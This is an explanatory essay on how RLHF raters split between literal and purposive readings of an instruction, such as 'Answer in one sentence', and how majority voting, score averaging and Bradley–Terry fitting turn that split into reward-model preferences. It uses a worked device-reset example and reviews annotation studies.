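# When Raters Read an Instruction Differently: How Combining Their Labels Shapes Reward Models and Assistant Behavior

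## How a disagreement about an instruction becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI assistants on people's judgments of their answers. Raters compare or score answers to a prompt. Developers convert these judgments into a numerical reward, then train the assistant further so that it is more likely to give answers with high rewards. The method suits goals that are hard to write down as rules, since people can often recognize a good answer without being able to define one.

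Raters may disagree about what an instruction requires. A literal reading takes it to require exactly what its words say, while a purposive reading takes it to require what its author was evidently trying to achieve. The two readings usually lead to the same answer, but when they don't, conscientious raters choose differently. Training needs one signal per item, and aggregation is any step that turns several raters' judgments of an item into that signal. How much of the disagreement survives depends on how the judgments are aggregated. The trained assistant may mix the two readings, evade both, or follow one of them every time.

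This difficulty appeared in early work on training language models from human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of several summaries. They found the task so ambiguous that honest labelers, themselves included, had trouble labeling consistently. They doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would resolve all the practical difficulties, and suggested less ambiguous tasks, such as asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary. Their raters were trading off qualities such as accuracy and coverage, which is a broader problem than a dispute over what an instruction means.

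### The reset question

A business that sells a household device instructs its support assistant to "Answer in one sentence" in every conversation. A customer asks how to reset the device, a process that takes five steps.

Answer L is one sentence that omits most of the reset: "Hold the small button on the back until the light turns amber." Answer P is a short numbered list: unplug the device and wait thirty seconds; hold the small button on the back while plugging it in again; keep holding until the light turns amber; let go; open the app and choose Restore. Answer M puts the same steps into one overlong sentence: "Unplug the device and wait thirty seconds, then hold the small button on the back while you plug it in again, keep holding until the light turns amber, let go, and finally open the app, where you choose Restore."

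A literal rater easily chooses L over P, because the business asked for one sentence and L is one sentence, while P is a list of five steps. The rater can choose L without thinking it is good customer support. The business may have reasons it does not explain, such as a small display or a text-message channel, and nobody can configure an assistant that overrides a clear limit whenever the limit looks unwise.

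A purposive rater asks why a business would write such a line, and the most likely reason is to spare customers long-winded replies. The business presumably also wants its devices to work again, but a customer who follows L would press a button on a device that should have been unplugged first. P is about as short as a complete answer can be without becoming hard to follow.

M follows the instruction literally and omits nothing, so some literal raters would rank it first. Suppose this one finds it nearly unreadable and ranks it second, behind L. The purposive rater also ranks it second, behind P, because although it includes every step, a customer with one hand on a button will lose their place. Neither rater ranks M first or last.

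### From judgments to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training process in three stages. Developers first train a language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it replies to a request instead of continuing the text. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Finally, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the assistant on the preference pairs themselves, but disagreement among raters still affects the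 assistant.

Raters usually either compare answers or score each one separately. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a dataset of each kind. In MultiPref, four raters compared two answers to a prompt, chose one or declared a tie, and marked the preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. For the reset question, the literal rater would choose L over P in a comparison, and might score L a 4 and P a 2. The purposive rater would choose P over L, and might score P a 5 and L a 2.

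Neither a comparison nor a score records how the rater interpreted the instruction. That interpretation is part of the hidden context, which is anything that affected a rater's judgment but that the reward model does not receive. The strength of a rater's preference can also be lost. Some early projects let raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale and then, as Lambert notes, reduced it to a binary signal for training, so a mild preference for L would cancel a strong one for P.

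Written guidelines for raters could in principle prevent the split, and Lambert describes them as intricate documents that cover corner cases and priorities. A guideline that makes every length limit binding would settle the reset question in favor of L over P. A guideline to reward answers that follow instructions and help the customer would not, since following instructions favors L and helping the customer favors P. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles usually leave such questions open, because a rater has to interpret the request and decide which principle takes priority in that case before choosing. The argument is philosophical and offers no new measurements, but it closely fits the reset question.

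Some preference data can be made without raters. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. Developers can generate one answer with that constraint in the prompt and another without it, then label the compliant one as preferred. "Answer in one sentence" is the same kind of constraint. A program that counts sentences would pass L and M and fail P, so the literal reading would enter the training data without any rater choosing it.

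### What a score gap means

To fit a reward model to comparisons, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choice. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The gap between the two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal, about 73 percent if A scores 1 point higher, and about 95 percent if A scores 3 points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes no predictions. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each recorded pair, the penalty is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far higher and grows as the rejected answer's score rises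 above it.

If six raters in ten prefer P to L, the reward gap that reproduces their share is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. At this point, the gap reflects how often raters across the pool prefer P. In the last stage of training, it becomes an incentive, because the assistant receives 0.41 more reward for P than for L in every conversation, including those in which the four raters who preferred L would have been right.

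### Three treatments of a split

Of those ten raters, six chose P and four chose L. Developers can keep only the majority label, which is the option most raters chose. The training set then holds a single entry for the item, P over L, the same entry that ten unanimous raters would have produced. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard practice.

When raters give scores instead of comparisons, developers can average them. The scores given earlier average 3.8 for P and 2.8 for L, and the reward model learns to predict those averages. Training on the individual scores with a squared-error penalty has the same target, because the mean minimizes squared error. The minority's scores still affect the result, narrowing the gap between the answers to one point from the three points that ten purposive raters would have given. But an answer can also average 3.8 when nearly every rater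 thinks it deserves a 4, and here no rater gave P a 4.

The remaining treatment keeps every label as a separate training item, six for P over L and four for L over P. For this pair taken alone, the Bradley–Terry penalty is smallest when P scores 0.41 above L. A soft label, which records the share of raters behind each option, gives the same gap if developers weight the penalty by 0.6 and 0.4. A real reward model must also fit thousands of other pairs, so it may learn a different gap. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues for the claim that a Bradley–Terry fit across different hidden contexts amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others on average.

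Some disagreements are removed before any of these treatments can be applied. The original public release of HelpSteer2 contained about 10,000 items and left out those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the fuller set of about 12,000 pairs because they wanted to study the disagreements. Dropping a disputed item removes both the literal and the purposive judgment, so the reward model's score for a similar question depends on what it has learned from easier ones.

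### What the assistant can do with two readings

Once trained, the assistant faces the customer's question itself. Its possible responses fall into five kinds.

| Behavior | Definition | In the reset example |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Answer on one reading without mentioning the other | The assistant gives L, or gives P, and stops there |
| Blend | Give one answer that partly satisfies each reading | The assistant gives M |
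| Hedge | Answer vaguely or with qualifications, so that neither reading is clearly served | "Resetting usually takes a few steps that can vary, so it may be worth checking the manual." |
| Enumerate | State the possible readings and answer each | The assistant explains that it can answer in one sentence or in full, then gives both L and P |
| Clarify | Ask which reading was meant before answering | "Would you like the one-sentence version or all five steps?" |

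The blend, M, and the vague sentence about the manual can both look like compromises, but only M contains a working procedure. Razeghi includes refusal among the ways a system may respond to an underspecified request, but it makes little sense for a device reset and is not among the five responses.

According to Zhang and colleagues, developers instruct many assistants to respond to an unclear prompt by asking for clarification or listing the possible interpretations, rather than settling on one. The instruction in the reset example makes both difficult. An answer that lists the interpretations is longer than one sentence, so it violates the literal reading. A clarifying question fits in one sentence, but it goes to the customer, who did not write the instruction and cannot know what the business meant. The customer can only say which answer would be more useful, which the purposive rater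 was already considering.

Commitment also has to be judged over many conversations, because an assistant samples its answers. One that gives P six times in ten and L the other four commits to one answer each time but has no settled policy. Razeghi makes the related point that such choices show up only in the distribution of responses a model generates, so a fixed set of candidate answers does not reveal them.

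### Why raters split

Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement among raters as noise or signal. For the reset question, the answer depends on why the raters split, and at least three different reasons can produce the same ten labels.

One source of disagreement is rater error. A hurried rater may not notice that L leaves out the first step, or may mistake P's numbered items for one sentence with line breaks. Errors like these vary from rater to rater, so collecting more labels dilutes them and a majority vote is sensible. A majority vote is not sensible when raters share a mistake, such as favoring whichever answer is longer. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreement in their two datasets did not come from error.

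Raters can also disagree because they are uncertain what one author meant. The business had something in mind when it wrote its instruction, and two careful raters guess differently about what that was. A short message to the business would settle the question. Until someone sends it, the 60 percent share for P is at best a rough estimate of the probability that the business would accept the list, and only as good as the raters' guesses.

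Pitis and colleagues formalize this guessing. A prompt only partly specifies its author's intent, so the rater first infers an intent and then judges the answers by it. The Bradley–Terry formula holds separately for each intent. Suppose six of ten raters infer the purposive intent and choose P with 95 percent probability, while the other four infer the literal intent and choose L with 95 percent probability. The score gap within each group is close to 3, in opposite directions. In the pooled labels, P wins about 59 percent of the time, a gap of less than 0.4. A group of nearly indifferent raters would produce the same result, although almost all of these raters had a firm view.

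The remaining reason is that different authors use the same words to mean different things. One business sends its replies as text messages, and its system cuts off everything after the first full stop. Another has a chat window with room for longer replies and wrote "Answer in one sentence" because the assistant used to ramble. A rater is right to choose L when picturing the first business and P when picturing the second. Asking one business what it meant would not show what the other meant. Pitis and colleagues similarly attribute inconsistent preference labels to two causes, incomplete instructions and diverse principals, the people whose wishes are at stake. Zhang and colleagues put both causes in one category, task underspecification, where two answers address "distinct, valid interpretations of the task", and did not sort those interpretations into literal and purposive.

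Raters may also agree about what a business wanted and still disagree about whether the assistant should act on that when it conflicts with the instruction's wording. Some businesses want an assistant that follows the wording strictly and others do not, so this disagreement belongs with the case of different authors. In that case, the share of raters who favor P is a poor guide to how many of the businesses that write the instruction would be content with five steps, because it depends on which kind of business the raters had in mind.

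## What annotation studies show about why raters disagree

### How often raters split

Raters who compare AI answers often disagree. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose prompts come mostly from real conversations between users and AI systems. They counted a pair of answers as diverging when raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which every rater declared a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on about 39 percent of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of the pairs in HelpSteer2.

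Raters disagreed strongly on 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, with each answer significantly preferred by at least one rater. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a wider gap as a significant one.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. A version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both closer to chance than to full agreement. Standard reward models nonetheless score many disputed pairs about as decisively as undisputed ones.

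### Sorting the causes

To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of cause. Three of them then coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, assigning as many causes to a pair as seemed to apply. Kappa, which gave credit only for identical sets of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, set up to give partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Even the people who wrote the categories applied them differently fairly often, so the shares below are approximate.

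| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which valid interpretation of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
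| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the request is beyond the assistant | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

If the shares for task underspecification hold across the full datasets, raters disagreed about how to interpret the prompt on about 8 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 5 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

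Zhang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," which refers to a database program. In one answer, the assistant speaks as the server and describes itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it agrees to pretend, prints the command prompt a database user would see, and asks what to do next. The user might want a character who talks or a simulated database that accepts commands, and a rater has to guess which.

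This case has two readings, but neither is clearly the literal one. A purposive rater might choose the command prompt, guessing that the user wants to practice typing queries. A literal rater might choose it too, because a real database server waits for commands and doesn't describe its own design.

The category does not separate literal from purposive interpretations, so 20 and 22 percent are not estimates of how often raters split this way. The split may be much rarer, because a prompt can be ambiguous in many other ways. Some of these disputes may also be counted under other causes. For example, a coder could reasonably file the dispute over the reset question under verbosity or format, because the answers differ in length and layout. To assign it to task underspecification, the coder would need to know what each rater took the instruction to require.

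### Which instructions divide people

Explicit numerical limits cause little disagreement about meaning. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested whether language models obey a word limit equally well however it is phrased. As a check, five people judged whether each phrasing required exactly the stated number of words. The phrasings ranged from "Answer using exactly N words" to roundabout versions such as "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." For every phrasing, at least 90 percent of the judgments were yes. All five people said yes to both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words," although the models complied 12.2 percentage points less often with the second.

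The panel had only five English speakers, and they judged what the instruction required, whereas a preference rater judges which answer is better. The literal and purposive raters in the reset example agree that "one sentence" means one sentence but still choose different answers. Zhan and colleagues also selected tasks that the models could answer within any of the limits, from 5 to 12 words, so an answer could obey the limit and still serve the purpose of the request.

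People agree less when a message only implies what its writer wants. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, had 51 annotators read 30 short messages and decide whether each writer mainly wanted information, wanted guidance, or was expressing a feeling. Under their rules, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" counts as a request for guidance, though it contains no question. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two raters, was 0.414, and any two annotators chose the same category about 61 percent of the time. All 51 agreed on at least one message, but on the most divisive one only 43 percent chose the most popular category.

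Hota and Jokinen wrote the messages to fit their three categories, so messages from real users may be harder to sort. Their annotators had to infer an unstated purpose, which is part of what a purposive rater does, but did not have to weigh it against a conflicting explicit instruction. In a second experiment, 84 participants rated answers to the same messages, and gave higher scores for relevance and quality when the model had received a brief description of what that type of message implies. Raters thus seem to favor answers that serve an implied aim, at least when the wording does not forbid them.

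Other prompts have several answers that the same people would accept, but a forced choice keeps only the winning one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so either year can be right depending on what the question means. They recruited 20 Malaysian participants and assigned three to each of 107 prompts. Each participant marked three answers as acceptable or not, with a short written reason. On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

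The 79 percent figure is weak evidence that the discarded answers reflect shared views. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers independently and at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers accepted by at least two of three raters. The written reasons are better evidence, since Chua and colleagues report that many expressed coherent local, practical or cultural perspectives.

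Their prompts also limit what we can learn about instructions from the result. Chua and colleagues drew the topics from Malaysian online discussions, concentrated on value-laden situations, and intended the three answers to include agreement, disagreement and a balanced position. Participants may disagree about religion or ethnic policy while understanding the prompt in the same way. The independence question is closer to a dispute over interpretation, but it does not involve a conflict between an instruction's wording and its aim.

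### Rules whose words and purpose conflict

Experiments on how people apply rules do create that conflict. They grew out of a debate in legal philosophy between followers of H. L. A. Hart, who hold that a rule's text is at least sometimes enough to determine whether it covers a case, and followers of Lon Fuller, who hold that nobody can understand a rule without considering its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, examined which account better describes how ordinary people apply rules.

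A later experiment shows the design most clearly. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, recruited 120 people online and kept 115 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or failed attention checks. The four rules banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule had four cases, in which a character violated only its text, only its purpose, both or neither. Participants read all 16 cases and rated how strongly they agreed that the character broke the rule.

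The restaurant banned dogs to keep unruly pets from disturbing customers. A man who brings in an unruly dog violates both the rule's text and its purpose. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates only the text, and a man with a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose. Someone who comes to dinner with colleagues violates neither. In the reset example, the five-step list is like the guide dog, because it breaks the words of "Answer in one sentence" while serving their likely aim. The one-sentence answer that omits most of the steps is like the monkey, because it follows the words but not their likely aim.

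Both text and purpose affected people's judgments. The estimated effect of violating the text was 3.08 points on the rating scale for previously published cases and 2.78 points for new cases that Nunes and colleagues wrote to match them. Different people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points. Four language models judged the same cases, and their ratings varied less from run to run, with average standard deviations between 0.57 and 0.70, but the difference from people was statistically significant for only two of the models.

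Struchiner and colleagues found that people gave more weight to text than to purpose overall, but leaned toward purpose when conditions encouraged spontaneous judgment and toward text when conditions encouraged analysis. They concluded that the two approaches vary within individuals as well as between them. If the same holds for annotation, a rater working quickly through a long queue may choose the five-step list but choose the single sentence on a slower day.

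Labels also depend on who the raters are. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) found a widespread tendency to follow a rule's letter over its spirit in a survey experiment at 15 sites in different countries. The tendency varied markedly in strength between sites because moral judgments of the act influenced people more in some places. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral judgments aside. Two annotation teams with the same guidelines could therefore produce different majority labels for the reset question if one team came from a different country or had legal training.

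Incentives to agree can also favor the literal reading. In one experiment in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, participants adhered more closely to a rule's literal meaning when they played a game in pairs that favored matching answers but did not let them communicate. The researchers' explanation is that people whose moral views differ can still predict that others will see the same words. An annotation company that rewards raters for matching their colleagues might create the same pressure. Agreement would rise, but the developer would learn less about what the instruction's author wanted.

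These experiments separate a rule's text from its purpose more cleanly than any of the preference data, but they still differ from annotation. The researchers told participants the rule's purpose, while the raters in the reset example have to guess why the business wrote its instruction. Participants also judged only whether someone broke a rule, not whether the person acted well. Someone can think that the blind man technically broke the rule and still want the restaurant to admit him. Similarly, a rater might say that the five-step list violates the instruction and still choose it as the better answer, so the tendency to favor text in these studies may not carry over to preference labels.

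A better test would keep the instruction the same and change the reason behind it, as one study in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) did. In that study, 149 people read about a summer camp that banned "cannonballing" into the pool. Some learned that the splashes ruined children's art at a nearby tent, others that the noise distracted the children. The 28 scenarios then varied whether the jump would do that harm and who else it would help or hurt. In one, there was no art class that day, and in another, a child had to get into the water quickly to escape a bee. Researchers could similarly give raters the reset question and tell some about the text-message business and others about the business whose assistant used to ramble. If the preferred answer changed with the reason, the raters would be following the instruction's purpose.

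### How much of the disagreement is error

Researchers disagree about how much of this variation developers should try to keep. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that the field first treated disagreement as noise, then as a useful signal for improving models, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They say legitimate variation cannot and should not be eliminated. They distinguish it from annotation errors, such as those caused by carelessness, misunderstood guidelines or faulty interfaces, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. The paper reports no new experiments.

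Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that fewer than a quarter of disagreements come from pure annotation error. That probably overstates what the coding can show. The errors category covers mistakes in the AI answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, so it does not measure how often raters themselves slip up. The coders were also looking for reasons sensible people might disagree about a pair, and they could usually find one. If a rater clicked the wrong button on a pair whose answers differed in length, a coder would probably attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

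Raters who disagree with themselves provide stronger evidence of error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such raters in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, and PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use 100-point scales. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical prompt and answer at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave a simple exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a survey-research term for responses people give without holding an opinion. In another 14, raters seemed to have constructed their preferences on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about a celebrity's merits as a role model 87 once and 54 another time.

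In PluriHarms, 100 people rated pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. About 71 percent of ratings differed by 15 points or less within a pair, but 16.7 percent differed by more than 30. One rater scored instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

These inconsistencies affect the combined labels. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They argue that developers should find out whether responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

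The 18.6 percent figure shows how much a majority label can depend on who is in the pool. It does not establish that filtering improved the labels, because the removed raters were also the more lenient ones and there was no independent standard of harm to check against. The scale may also create part of the pattern, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary and so will look both consistent and strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

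Filtering for consistency would also do little to reduce disagreement between literal and purposive readings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently and pass every retest. A rater who always enforces length limits and one who always ignores them would also both pass the filter, and their disagreement would make up a larger share of the disagreement that remained. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this kind of disagreement as a measurement fault, to be fixed by improving the question that raters answer.

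Whether a clearer question would help depends on why the raters read the instruction differently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of disagreement in safety labels. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging a whole conversation when told to judge only the AI's reply, which quality control can address. The policy may be vaguely worded and need rewriting. Or annotators may hold different values, in which case someone has to decide whose views to include. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the last two is blurry, because clarifying the wording often means choosing between values. For example, a guideline that made every length limit binding would favor the businesses that want strict compliance.

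Asking raters to explain themselves is expensive, and people often report their own reasoning inaccurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each annotator's standards from their labels. They used an AI model to mark which of 483 safety-related concepts appeared in a text, then fitted a simple rule for each annotator that predicted "unsafe" from the concepts present. In a test on labels from AI annotators, the method predicted more than 80 percent correctly. Developers could in principle sort literal from purposive raters similarly, by marking whether each answer obeys the wording of its instruction and whether it serves the likely aim. They would need several labels from each rater on answers that meet only one of these criteria, and someone would first have to decide what each instruction's likely aim was.

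## What voting, averaging and pairwise fitting learn from split labels

Suppose ten raters, six purposive and four literal, score each of the three answers to the reset question from 0 to 10. The literal raters give 10 to L, the single sentence that omits most of the steps, and 0 to P, the numbered list. The purposive raters do the reverse. Everyone gives 7 to M, the overlong sentence that contains all the steps. These scores are invented to show what each method does with the same opinions.

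| Answer | Literal raters (4) | Purposive raters (6) | Average score | Average win rate | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.27 |
| M | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

Averaging picks M, the blend. Four raters in ten give P a 0, so P cannot average more than 6, and both groups score M above 6. If the literal raters gave P a 3 instead, its average would rise to 7.2 and it would win. Averaging therefore relies on raters using the scale in the same way. A rater who marks a poor answer 0 affects the result more than one who holds the same opinion but marks it 3.

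Majority voting picks P. The training set records P over L, P over M and M over L, each decided by six votes to four. A single ranking fits all three labels, so the reward model can always lower its training loss slightly by widening the gaps between scores. The gaps keep growing until training ends or a separate penalty on large scores stops them.

P also ranks first when all thirty individual comparisons are kept, but by a small margin. It wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while M wins 50 percent and L wins 40 percent. No set of Bradley–Terry scores exactly matches all three pairwise preferences. A gap of 0.41 between P and M would match the 60 percent preference for P, and the same gap between M and L would match the 60 percent preference for M. But P would then score 0.81 above L, which predicts that 69 percent of raters prefer P to L, when only 60 percent do. The best fit spreads the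 error across the pairs by placing the answers about 0.27 apart. It predicts 57 percent for P over M and 63 percent for P over L.

### Why pairwise fitting counts wins

Win rates and fitted scores agree because of a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). When hidden context affects the labels, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to the others on offer. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

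The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If the predicted total were too low, raising the answer's score would reduce the penalty, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. In the example, the fit predicts that P wins 57 percent of the time against M and 63 percent against L, which gives the same total as the actual 60 percent against each. The totals match even when all the individual predictions are wrong, as they are here. Since an answer's predicted total rises with its score, answers with more wins must receive higher scores.

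*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the matching of totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. These early versions assumed that choices followed a Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what the result means for preference training, where people disagree for reasons the reward model isn't given.

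They also gave a second description of the Borda count that explains why averaging and fitting disagree about M. An answer's Borda count is the share of answers that a rater scores below it, with ties counting half, averaged over all raters. A literal rater who gives P a 6 affects the fit the same way as one who gives it a 0, because both place it last. Averaging rewards M because its score of 7 is close to the top of the scale, but pairwise fitting uses only its rank, which is second in both groups.

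According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), direct preference optimization has the same aggregation problem because it still fits a difference in reward between two answers.

None of these results is specifically about literal and purposive readings. Siththaranjan and colleagues come closest, remarking that annotators who interpret the labeling instructions differently may be labeling by different objectives without anyone recording it. They mean instructions to the annotators, whereas the reset question involves an instruction to the assistant. The theorem covers both because it makes no assumption about what the hidden context is.

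### How the choice of answers changes the winner

Suppose the developers add a fourth answer, M2, a wordier version of M that every rater ranks just below M. The literal ranking becomes L, M, M2, P, and the purposive ranking becomes P, M, M2, L. Each rater still ranks the original three answers in the same order as before.

Each answer now has three opponents, and its Borda points are the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each one. P gets 0.6 against each opponent, for a total of 1.8. M still gets 0.4 against P and 0.6 against L, but it also gets 1 against M2, for a total of 2.0. M, the blend, now wins, although 60 percent of raters still prefer P to M. The fitted scores are about 0.54 for M and 0.32 for P, so the reward model predicts that 55 percent of raters prefer M to P, when only 40 percent do.

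The literal answer can win in the same way if the developers instead add L2 and L3, two vaguer versions of L that every rater ranks just below it, with L2 ahead of L3.

| Answers compared | Borda points | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| L, M, P | P 1.2, M 1.0, L 0.8 | P |
| L, M, P, M2 | M 2.0, P 1.8, L 1.2, M2 1.0 | M |
| L, M, P, L2, L3 | L 2.8, P 2.4, M 2.2, L2 1.8, L3 0.8 | L |

So the same ten raters, with the same opinions, can produce a reward model that favors the purposive answer, the blend or the literal answer. The average scores of L, M and P do not depend on which other answers are present, and P wins every majority vote in all three cases.

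M2 helps M because raters agree that M2 is worse than M. If they had split evenly between the two, M and M2 would each have earned 1.5 points and P would still have won with 1.8. The literal raters also have to rank M2 above P. An answer that everyone puts last, such as a string of random words, adds one point each to L, M and P and doesn't change their order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example in which three of five people rank blue first, but red wins the Borda count by seven points to six.

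Candidate answers usually come from the model under training, so the assistant's habits can influence how raters' opinions combine. Halpern and colleagues make this explicit by defining an answer's Borda score as its chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate. In the example, if L, M and P are equally common, the blend overtakes P once M2 makes up more than one in seven of the candidates. If a model often wrote clumsy one-sentence answers, its better one-sentence answers would beat more of the candidates, and their scores would rise even if no purposive rater's preferences changed.

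Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda rule tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to. In the reset question, whether this happens depends on the other candidates. When L, M and P are the only candidates, M comes second in both rankings and wins exactly half its comparisons however the raters divide, so the larger group's favorite beats it unless the groups are equal in size. M's broad acceptability earns it extra wins only when the pool also contains weaker answers. Real candidate pools probably contain many such answers, but the number depends on chance in sampling.

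Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed fix by Procaccia and colleagues, a version of Bradley–Terry fitting that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Answers in crowded regions count for less, so adding a near-copy barely changes the other scores. This guarantee assumes that preferences change smoothly, so that raters split almost evenly between two almost identical answers. M and M2 violate that assumption because every rater prefers M to M2. Even if M and M2 each counted for half as much as L or P, M would still lead P, with a weighted win rate of 0.583 to 0.567, counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie.

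### When the fit agrees with average scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use average utility as a benchmark, where utility is the value an answer has for a given rater. A model trained to predict scores directly, with a squared-error penalty, recovers this average even when hidden context is present. Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers in the same order as the average under narrower conditions. Each rater's departure from the average must behave like random noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for every answer. The difference between two such departures must also have a real chance of falling close to zero, on either side.

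Carelessness can meet this condition, since a tired rater might overrate one answer and underrate the next with no connection between the two mistakes. A split between readings cannot meet it, because each rater follows a consistent interpretation. A purposive rater scores P 4 points above the average and L 4 points below it, while a literal rater scores P 6 points below and L 6 points above. Anyone who knows a rater's departure from the average on P can therefore work out the departure on L, and both raters score M at the average.

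Pairwise fitting can disagree with both averaging and majority voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Sixty percent of raters value the first answer at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value the second at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the answer with the higher average. But the fit ranks the second answer highest because it wins 40 percent of comparisons against the first and 90 percent against the third, for an average of 65 percent, while the first wins 60 percent against each of the others.

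They also checked the theory by fitting scores to artificial data in which each answer was a number between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 was worth its own value to every rater. An answer of 0.8 or higher was worth twice its value to half of the raters and nothing to the other half, so an answer at 0.9 had an average worth of 0.9. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks that answer below one worth 0.6 to everybody. A disputed answer can thus score lower than an undisputed one with a lower average worth.

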